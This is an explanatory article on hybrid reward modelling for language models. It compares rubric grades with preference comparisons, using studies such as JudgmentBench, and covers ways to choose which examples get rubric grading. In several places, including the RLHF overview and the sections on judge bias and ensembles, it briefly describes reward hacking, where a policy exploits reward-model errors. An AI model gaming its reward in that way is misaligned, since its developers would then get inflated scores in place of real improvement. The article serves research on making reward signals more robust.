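# Hybrid reward modelling: rubric grading for critical examples, preference comparisons for routine ones

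## What hybrid reward modelling is

Hybrid reward modelling is an approach to training language models that grades a chosen subset of answers in detail against a written rubric and only compares the rest in pairs. Both kinds of judgment are used to train a reward model, whose scores or comparisons provide the training signal for another model. Rubric grades cost more than comparisons, so developers reserve them for the examples where they should help most.

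Developers need a reward model because, for most requests, nobody can write a function that measures the quality of an answer. A program can check a sum or run code, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, explains that developers use comparisons instead because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

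Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between answers to train a language model, known as the policy. The policy writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, annotators mark which answer they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The policy then writes new answers, which the reward model scores in place of the annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This lets the policy learn from far more answers than people have labelled. However, if the policy produces answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, training makes such answers more probable too. The measured reward then rises without the answers improving in the intended way, which researchers call reward hacking.

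### A score from comparisons

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Annotators often record it on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain win or loss before training. To get from wins and losses to a score, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison:

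P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) writes the training penalty for each pair as −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when the rejected answer is ahead by 2, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change it most. Some of those pairs will be mislabelled, since preference data is noisy and, as the same paper notes, often comes from language model annotators.

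The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no zero point or pass mark. The comparison data is also only relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. Yet in reinforcement learning, the reward model usually has to score answers one at a time. *PaTaRM* (2025), which introduces a method for extracting single-answer scores from paired data, argues that absolute labels are expensive and that comparisons do not match how the model is later used.

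### A score from a rubric

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader marks one answer on its own. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, require that the criteria be written in ordinary language, stand in a stated relation to one another, divide into independent units, and allow someone else to check each unit and reach the same verdict. The rubric score is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

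rubric score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and divides by the total weight so that scores stay comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. It sorts criteria into four kinds with fixed weights: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. A Pitfall criterion is worded positively ("the answer avoids …"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the error it names.

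An invented case shows the two methods side by side. A user writes, "I take warfarin and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. In answer A, the policy advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and suggests a heat pad, but names no other painkiller. In answer B, it approves ibuprofen for a few days with food, mentions paracetamol as a second option and also suggests a heat pad.

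An annotator who compares the two prefers A, and the dataset gains one line: A over B. Training then widens the gap between r(A) and r(B). A grader with a four-criterion rubric, using the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, produces this:

| Criterion | Kind and weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | Important, 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
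| Suggests relief without drugs | Optional, 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen | Pitfall, 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric score | total 2.9 | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 1.0/2.9 = 0.34 |

Both methods rank A above B, but the grades also identify the faults, including the one in A, while the comparison doesn't record them. If B is compared with a third answer that recommends a double dose of ibuprofen, B wins. The dataset records that win in exactly the same form as A's win over B, although B could still put the user in hospital.

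Adding up the points also hides which criteria an answer met. Suppose the policy warns of the bleeding, recommends ibuprofen anyway, and offers nothing else. That answer meets only the Essential criterion and scores 1.0/2.9, the same 0.34 as answer B, though its faults are different. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed points for this reason and instead use a statistical model to estimate quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, in which a grader reads all the criteria and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. This beat the fixed sum in their experiments, though the sum is easier to inspect.

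In most current work the grader is an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers. LLM judges make the distinction between a grader and a reward model less clear. A classic reward model outputs only a number, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that such models lead the standard benchmarks but give opaque scores that surface features can sway. A generative reward model writes a critique of the answer's strengths and faults before giving its verdict. Readers can follow its reasoning, but its verdicts vary more from run to run. An LLM judge with a rubric falls between these two types and can serve as a reward model once its verdicts are combined into a score. A hybrid design can use any of the three.

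### Critical and routine examples

The design divides the training data into critical and routine examples. A critical example is one that the developer chooses for rubric grading because an error on it would have serious consequences, is likely, or would be informative to catch. The warfarin question qualifies for the first reason alone. A request to summarise a long contract might qualify because judges often assess such summaries incorrectly. A question in a language that is rare in the reward model's training data might qualify because one careful grade there would improve the model more than another hundred in English. A routine example gets only a preference comparison. A request for cat names would normally be routine.

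Whether an example is critical depends on the current reward model and policy as well as the prompt. As the reward model improves, some errors become less likely, and as the policy changes, it starts to make new ones. Classifying an example as routine is also a prediction that can be wrong. If the developer misclassifies a dangerous question as routine, its only label is a comparison, which may look ordinary. A hybrid scheme therefore needs an overlap sample of examples that receive both a rubric grade and a comparison, including some from the routine side. The overlap also helps to relate the two kinds of score, since a rubric score of 0.76 is the share of the available weight that a response earned, while a Bradley–Terry score of 0.76 can be interpreted only through its difference from another score.

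### Where the split can fall

A developer can separate critical from routine examples at three points in the process, and the choice determines what the separation saves.

When the developer collects labels, the split determines who judges each example and how, which saves annotators' time. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, cites a system of this type from *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), in which Miranda, Wang and colleagues learn to route each example to either a human or an AI annotator. Their routing problem closely resembles the one here, so their system is relevant to choosing examples. But both routes produce preferences, so it doesn't show what a rubric would add.

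When the developer trains the reward model, the split determines what information the model can learn from in each example. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 labelled only with the preferred outcome. It takes this one-in-five proportion from an earlier system, RM-NLHF. The outcome-only pairs cover general assistance, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and writing. This is close to the training stage of a hybrid design, with critiques in place of rubric grades. The setup can test whether a model learns well from a mixture of detailed and outcome-only labels, but not whether a developer gains by carefully choosing which fifth of the examples gets the detailed ones.

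During policy training, the split determines which judge scores each new answer, which saves computation. Gunjal and colleagues have the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, and their rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria, so checking every criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt. Chen and colleagues describe a system that splits the scoring during training, using automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either signal alone. That result supports matching the judge to the question, although the judge that needed less computation was an answer check rather than a preference model.

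These choices are independent. A team could grade a tenth of its examples by rubric, train one ordinary reward model on all the data, and use it to score every answer during reinforcement learning, without routing. Another team could train its reward model only on comparisons and use a rubric judge for medical questions.

### Rubrics for some examples or for all

Many systems use two signals but aren't hybrid in this sense, because they apply both to every example. StitchCUDA, which Chen and colleagues include in their survey, pairs rubric rewards with rewards for code that runs, so the policy gains nothing from code that satisfies the rubric but doesn't work. *C2* (2026) is closer to the hybrid design, but well over 90% of its examples end up with rubrics. It starts with 5,000 preference pairs, has a model write one helpful and one deliberately misleading rubric for each, and keeps 4,903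 pairs when training one base model and 4,648 when training another.

*C2* raises the question of why a hybrid design should ration rubrics if a language model can write one for nearly every example. One reason is the cost of applying them, which Yazdani and colleagues also emphasise, since more criteria mean more calls to the judge. The other is quality. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics could consult a reference answer, and 32.0% when it could not. The better rubrics drew on expert knowledge, which is scarce. This is a stronger reason to ration experts' attention than to ration rubrics themselves, and a developer who already has good reference answers for every prompt has less reason to adopt a hybrid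 scheme.

### A design without a settled name

Researchers have no agreed term for grading some examples by rubric and using preference comparisons for the rest. The design combines ideas from several lines of work: choosing which examples to label, routing between human and AI annotators, training generative reward models on critiques, and using rubrics as rewards. Published experiments test these parts one at a time. No known experiment compares the complete design with both rubrics alone and comparisons alone at equal cost.

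Schools and universities have long used rubrics for marking. Chen and colleagues date the spread of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026, though a few earlier systems, including DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, had already used explicit rules in training. By then, reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer, and developers wanted the same gains in medicine, law and writing, where no program can. Preference-based reward models were the obvious substitute for verification, but Gunjal and colleagues object that they reward length and formatting and need large volumes of comparisons. HealthBench, published in 2025, gave an example of what could replace them, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians had written for 5,000 medical conversations.

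Language models had also become good enough to write and apply such criteria. In the HealthBench experiment, a policy trained with an LLM judge and no rubric scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Training with the best model-written rubrics raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from human-written ones. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them, but the method also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms. The literature grew so quickly that a second overview, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), appeared within three months of the one by Chen and colleagues.

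Preference comparisons may capture qualities that a rubric misses, because an annotator who simply prefers one answer may be responding to something nobody thought to write down. Some advocates of rubrics nevertheless claim that rubrics make preference-based scores obsolete. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that training an opaque score on comparisons inherently invites reward hacking. Chen and colleagues hold that such scores are inadequate in principle, citing a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that, for any finite and fixed set of criteria, some true standard of quality exists that the set fails to capture altogether. If that proof counts against a single score, it counts at least as heavily against a rubric, which is itself a finite and fixed set of criteria.

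## What rubric grades and preference comparisons each measure, and at what cost

A hybrid design uses its experts' time to grade the critical examples against rubrics. In the most direct test so far, practising lawyers judged legal work both ways. Their comparisons put answers in the right order more often than their rubric grades did, and took less than half the time. The experiment tested judging rather than training, and much of the accuracy gap may come from a preference for longer answers. Even so, a developer needs some reason other than greater accuracy to choose the slower rubric grades.

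### The JudgmentBench experiment

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 30 tasks from a private collection that Harvey, a legal AI company, built to resemble the work of large US law firms. One task asks for a client email about what a company may do between signing and closing a merger, and another asks for the outline of a reply brief. Each of the 30 tasks has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed.

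To test the two methods, the researchers needed a correct ranking of the answers that didn't depend on either method, so they set the ranking before the answers were written. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each answer at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. They deliberately kept the levels close together. In a check, GPT-5.4 picked the excellent answer over the good one only 69% of the time.

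The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either graded all three by rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody judged the same task both ways. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours, which the researchers value at $48,500.

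| Measure | Guessing | Comparisons | Rubric grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0 | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate (share of single pairs in the intended order) | 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | – | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

Lawyers ordered more pairs correctly by comparison than by rubric in both litigation and transactional work. The gap was smallest among those with 20 or more years' experience, who ordered 55.7% of pairs correctly by comparison and 50.6% by rubric.

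### Why the two accuracy figures differ so much

Comparisons and rubrics differ much more in rank correlation than in win rate, although both measures describe the same judgments. This is partly because guessing earns a rank correlation of 0 but a win rate of 0.5. If we rescale the win rates so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1, they become 0.34 for comparisons and 0.08 for rubrics. That gap of about 0.25 is still only a third of the gap in rank correlation.

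Pooling explains most of the rest. The win rate counts each lawyer's judgment separately, whereas the rank correlation is calculated after combining all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one order, using the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and average scores for rubrics. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels within a task. If each lawyer were independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons did roughly that well, ordering two levels correctly in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

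The pooled rubric scores reached only 53% to 60%. Pooling removes mistakes that vary from one grader to the next, but if a rubric has no criterion for what makes the excellent answer better, every grader misses the same thing and adding graders doesn't help. Training a reward model also averages over many labels, so it can smooth out errors that vary between annotators, but the model will still learn the errors they share.

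### Length, ties and penalties

A preference for long answers would be a shared error. In the JudgmentBench data, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a judge who always chose the longer text would have picked the better answer far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after replacing each weaker answer with a new one that followed the same quality instructions but was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers' win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

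The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. Under this model, the win rate with length balanced would be 57%. That isn't far above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved in the main experiment, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the rubric figure hasn't been balanced for length.

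The 66% is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the rewriting changed only length. A longer legal memo may well contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to prefer it.

The rubrics had a different weakness. Most criteria didn't separate the levels. Excellent and intermediate answers earned the same points on a criterion in 75.4% of cases, while the excellent answer earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. When the researchers looked closely at five of the rubrics, they found that most items concerned completeness, and a strong model probably covers the main points even when its prompt asks for intermediate work. So a rubric can be correct on every line and still barely distinguish good answers from excellent ones. It might do much better at separating an adequate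 answer from a dangerous one, but the experiment wasn't designed to include dangerous answers. This is a serious gap for a hybrid design, since many examples are critical because an answer could be dangerous.

Penalties also made an LLM judge worse at separating excellent answers from intermediate ones. GPT-5.4 deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent answers and 1.9 from intermediate ones, perhaps because longer answers contain more to object to. Its average score was higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 37% of tasks with the deductions and in 83% without them. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' grades made little difference.

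All eight LLM judges in the study ordered pairs better by comparison than by rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 by comparison, well above the lawyers' rate, and 0.465 by rubric. Length and quality were almost inseparable in these pairs, so a high score could reflect a bias towards length as easily as good judgment.

There is also evidence that LLM judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that the judge was known to favour. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% when the judge gave absolute scores. In a reward model, this could matter more than a modest loss of accuracy because it leaves room for reward hacking.

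### Where rubrics have done better

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) judged preference labels by what a model learned from them. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of yes/no requirements, weighted by importance. It then scored two answers on every requirement, with small programs checking those that code can verify, such as whether a keyword appears. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one requirement and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on pairs ranked by existing reward models, including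 Skywork, then one of the leaders on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist labels | Skywork labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench (overall) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

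Checklists were the only source of labels that improved all five benchmark results. The same 72-billion-parameter judge produced labels that lowered all five when it worked without a checklist, so the judge's size alone does not explain the improvement. However, each kind of label did best on the benchmarks most like it. Checklists beat Skywork on the three that count how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, and Skywork did better on the two that compare whole answers.

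On RewardBench, the same checklists picked the better of two answers less often than Skywork did, with 80.7% against 89.9% on difficult chat questions. Yet training on the checklists' labels produced a better policy on three of the five benchmarks. JudgmentBench measures only how accurately labels order answers, so its result doesn't establish which label would be more useful in training.

On RewardBench's safety questions, checklists scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%. The checklists probably scored lower because a checklist drawn from a user's request mostly measures compliance, which is the wrong goal when the request is harmful. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. A developer who wants rubric grades for safety-critical examples will have to write safety criteria deliberately. Models wrote all these checklists and graded responses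 against them, so the experiment doesn't show how well human experts' rubric grades would work as training labels.

Support for expert rubrics comes mainly from research on grading. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to make LLM judges agree with human graders. It accepts that comparisons recovered the order better in JudgmentBench, but still recommends rubrics where a grade must be open to challenge.

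These findings are easier to reconcile if a judge mainly needs something to measure an answer against. *MENLO* (2025), which tests judges of native-like quality in 47 languages, reports that LLM judges improve when given either a rubric or a second answer. Adding a rubric helped much less when the judge already had two answers to compare, raising results by only about 1%. Judges with neither tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that they often scored preferred answers above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. This suggests that a rubric is most valuable when a judge has to score a single answer, as a reward model usually does in reinforcement learning.

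### How often the two formats disagree

The two kinds of label often conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings of single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. When they converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, the two formats disagreed in nearly 60% of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5.

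That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the human cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14%, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. The ratings were also overall impressions rather than rubric scores, and the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by current standards.

A later experiment found a similar rate of outright contradiction. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computing course both rate and compare the answers in 720 pairs, at different times. The same person's rating and comparison matched in 60% of cases and contradicted each other in 12%. When two people compared the same pair, their verdicts matched in 59% of cases and contradicted each other in 19%. Changing the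 format therefore affected the labels no more than changing the annotator did. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons were of higher quality than ratings.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called an answer "much" better (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (58.6%). Experts disagree with each other too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Agreement was higher in law than in the arts.

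With this much noise, a single conflict between a rubric score and a comparison doesn't show which label is wrong. A rubric score that conflicts with a strong preference deserves more attention than one that conflicts with a slight preference.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks beat a reference model's answers 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the rating-trained model's picks. When people rated answers singly, the rating-trained model's picks did slightly better. A developer who tests reward models with only one format therefore risks favouring the type of training label that matches that format.

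### Cost per answer and per pair

The median rubric time in JudgmentBench covers one grade, but ordering two answers by rubric requires grading both. That takes about 9.5 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for one preference comparison.

Comparisons lose their speed advantage as the number of answers grows. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that k answers need k rubric scores but up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. At the lawyers' median speeds, grading three answers takes about 14 minutes and comparing every pair about 6. With six answers, both methods take about 28 minutes. With 16, the number that Gunjal and colleagues' policy generated for each prompt, grading takes about 76 minutes and comparing every pair nearly four hours.

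Comparing every pair is rarely necessary. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts compare half the possible pairs in sets of 50 Chinese paintings. In a simulation, half the pairs gave almost the same order as all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.986.

Writing rubrics takes extra work, which JudgmentBench's times exclude because Harvey supplied the rubrics. With LLM judges, the price depends mainly on the number of calls. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 single ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, which they ran in both orders to cancel position bias. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a rating. Grading with a rubric multiplies the number of calls. Grading Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists took 92 hours on eight H100 graphics processors when the judge scored each requirement 25 times. Scoring each requirement five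 times cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### What each label is good for

Comparisons are better for ranking answers, especially when all of them are fairly good. The painting experiment supports this outside language. Each expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them, and the experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. But experts can share a bias, so closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the rankings are more accurate.

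An absolute standard requires judging some answers on their own, because a comparison has a winner even when every answer is bad. In the painting experiment, Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The resulting scores differed by an average of 0.282 points with comparisons alone, and by 0.157 when the researchers anchored the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. A few reliable grades can therefore set the scale for many comparisons.

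Such grades need explicit criteria. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script with a model solution but no points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale of 0 to 18.

Rubrics are also better for diagnosis and audit, because they record a verdict on each criterion. Yang and colleagues themselves say that rubrics may remain useful where someone needs to know why an answer did well or badly.

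In a hybrid design, the reason to grade critical examples by rubric is to catch serious faults and set a minimum standard. Comparisons may rank answers better, so critical examples should usually get a comparison as well. Based on the lawyers' times, this adds about two minutes to the nine and a half it takes to grade both answers.

### A pilot for one's own domain

None of these experiments shows whether rubric grades or preference comparisons would be more accurate for subjects such as nursing advice or tax questions. A developer can test this with 100 pairs of answers. Each format tends to look more accurate when its own labels are the standard, so the developer needs an independent way to know which answer in each pair is better. The simplest way is to deliberately add an error to one of the two answers.

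1. For each of 100 prompts, take a sound answer and make a second version with one known fault, such as a wrong dose or a missed deadline. Make the faulty version longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Ask an expert who won't take part in the judging to confirm each fault.
2. Have someone write the rubrics from the prompts alone, without seeing the faults.
3. Give each pair to four annotators. Two compare the answers, and two grade them separately by rubric, with answers to other prompts in between. Everyone uses both formats, but on different prompts.
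4. After a few days, have the annotators repeat some of their judgments, to measure how often they disagree with themselves.
5. For each format, record the share of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half, and the time taken. For the rubric grades, also record whether the grader marked down the planted fault and whether the faulty answer fell below the pass mark.

This gives 200 judged pairs per format. If the true gap were as large as JudgmentBench's 12.7 points, the margin of error would be about 9.5 points, or somewhat more because the same annotators judge many pairs. With half as many pairs, the margin would exceed 13 points and the gap could go undetected. At the lawyers' speeds, the main round would take about 6 hours of comparing and 32 of grading. If the pilot grows into a full ranking, *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) offers guidance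 from 101 datasets on how many judges and comparisons to use.

Planted faults are easier to define than natural ones, so a few dozen real pairs are worth adding, with a panel of senior experts discussing each pair to agree on the better answer. The developer should then break the results down by type of fault and by which answer was longer. If annotators catch wrong doses when grading by rubric but miss them when comparing answers, questions about doses belong among the critical examples. If they catch them just as reliably by comparison, the developer can reserve rubric grading for questions where it needs the reasons or a pass mark.

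## Choosing which examples get rubric grading, and how many

A pilot can show which kinds of fault annotators miss when they compare answers. The developer then has to search thousands of ungraded examples for those where such faults are likely. Four criteria can guide the choice: the harm an error would do, disagreement between annotators, the reward model's uncertainty, and the expected gain from a better label. Each misses some important errors. Researchers have mostly studied such criteria for deciding which pairs to label, or which to send to a person instead of a language model. No known experiment tests them for choosing which examples to grade by rubric.

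### Cost of error

The simplest rule is to grade the answers to a prompt by rubric if a bad answer could injure someone, lose them a court case or help them hurt others. A developer can list the subjects in advance, such as medication, legal deadlines and weapons, and have a classifier sort the prompts. This requires no reward model or earlier labels, so it works from the first day.

The subject is only a rough guide to danger, though. Garlic left in oil at room temperature can cause botulism, so a bad answer to a cookery question like "How do I store garlic in oil?" can be dangerous. Many medical questions are harmless, such as what the upper number in a blood pressure reading means. A rubric also doesn't always help when the stakes are high. If one answer explains how to build a weapon and the other declines, an annotator can pick the right one in seconds without a rubric. Rubric grading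 can also miss faults. Nagl cautions that rubrics for legal answers miss some fundamental errors.

### Annotator disagreement

One option is to use rubric grading for pairs on which two annotators pick different winners, since the grades can show which criterion divides them. This requires at least two comparisons of each pair, which doubles the cost of collecting preferences. It also flags many pairs. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. With that much disagreement, a developer who can grade only a tenth of the data needs another way to choose among the disputed pairs.

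Some of these disputes shouldn't be settled with a rubric. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories. It traces most disagreements to factors such as underspecified requests and differences in response style, and argues against treating them as simple noise in reward modelling. If a user asks for a poem about autumn, for example, one annotator may prefer rhyme and another free verse. A rubric with a criterion for rhyme would make their grades agree without making either preference right. A rubric is much more useful when annotators disagree about whether a drug is safe.

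The rule also misses any error that annotators share. If everyone prefers the longer answer, everyone agrees, and the pair looks settled.

### Reward model uncertainty

A reward model can help find the examples it judges poorly. Nearly equal scores for two answers are one sign of uncertainty, but they may only mean that the answers are equally good, in which case another label teaches the model little. Knowing how reliable the scores are is more useful.

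*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of small networks that all score the same answer. The average of their scores is the answer's score r, and the standard deviation σ measures how much their scores differ. Each answer's plausible scores range from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β sets the width. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, counts a prediction as confident when the two answers' ranges don't overlap. For example, if answer A's range is 1.0 to 1.8 and answer B's is 0.2 to 0.7, the prediction that A is better counts as confident. It would not if B's range extended to 1.3, because the two ranges would overlap.

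Choosing what to label in this way is a form of active learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, treats it as a sequence of experiments in which each new comparison should improve the estimated reward model as much as the budget allows. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, whereas most earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. However, the survey warns that these calculations rely on approximations that researchers haven't fully studied for deep networks.

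The experimental results conflict. In Melikidze and colleagues' system, 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, the ensemble scores the answers, and a selection rule picks two for an LLM judge to compare. Their two new selection rules pick pairs that could plausibly differ a lot in quality, rather than pairs for which the model's predictions are most uncertain. The resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotations.

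Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such advantage. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh answers from the policy itself. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Active selection did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness test with one judge, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 points, with wide variation between runs, while active selection left them almost unchanged.

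The source of the answers may explain the difference. Thirty models of different sizes write answers of very uneven quality, so it matters which two the system compares. Answers from a single policy may be similar enough that most pairs are about equally useful. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites another negative result, a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble-based selection for language reward models did no better than random choice. A developer should therefore compare any uncertainty rule with random selection before adopting it.

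### Confident mistakes

Selecting examples by uncertainty also misses errors that the reward model makes with high confidence. Suppose its training data contains thousands of comparisons in which annotators preferred warm, practical answers, and none in which such an answer overlooked a drug interaction. On the warfarin question from the first section, it gives 3.0 to answer B, which cheerfully approves ibuprofen, and 0.5 to answer A, which advises against it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give a 92% predicted probability that B is better. An uncertainty rule would leave this pair among the routine examples, although the mistake could put someone in hospital.

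The model is confident because everything in its training data supports the same verdict. An ensemble doesn't solve this if all its members learn from that data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains that averaging several judges doesn't remove the errors they share, so a policy can still exploit them. *CAMEL* (2026), which has a reward model reconsider only its low-confidence verdicts, reports that high-confidence verdicts are much more accurate but still include mistakes. Many of those mistakes remained when the researchers had the model reconsider them too.

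A hybrid design compares every pair, so it can find some confident mistakes where a comparison contradicts a confident prediction. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) does this for image generation. It separates pairs that its rubrics rank wrongly by a small margin from those they rank wrongly by a large margin, and uses both groups to write new criteria. It stops using a pair after selecting it more than four times, because a pair that the rubrics repeatedly rank wrongly may be mislabelled.

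*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreements between a reward model and its training labels to decide which text pairs people should label. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the system trains a reward model on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice than the other text. Pairs near the bottom, where the other text scores higher, are likely to be mislabelled. The system reverses the most extreme of these labels and sends the next ones to people. It repeats the process over several rounds.

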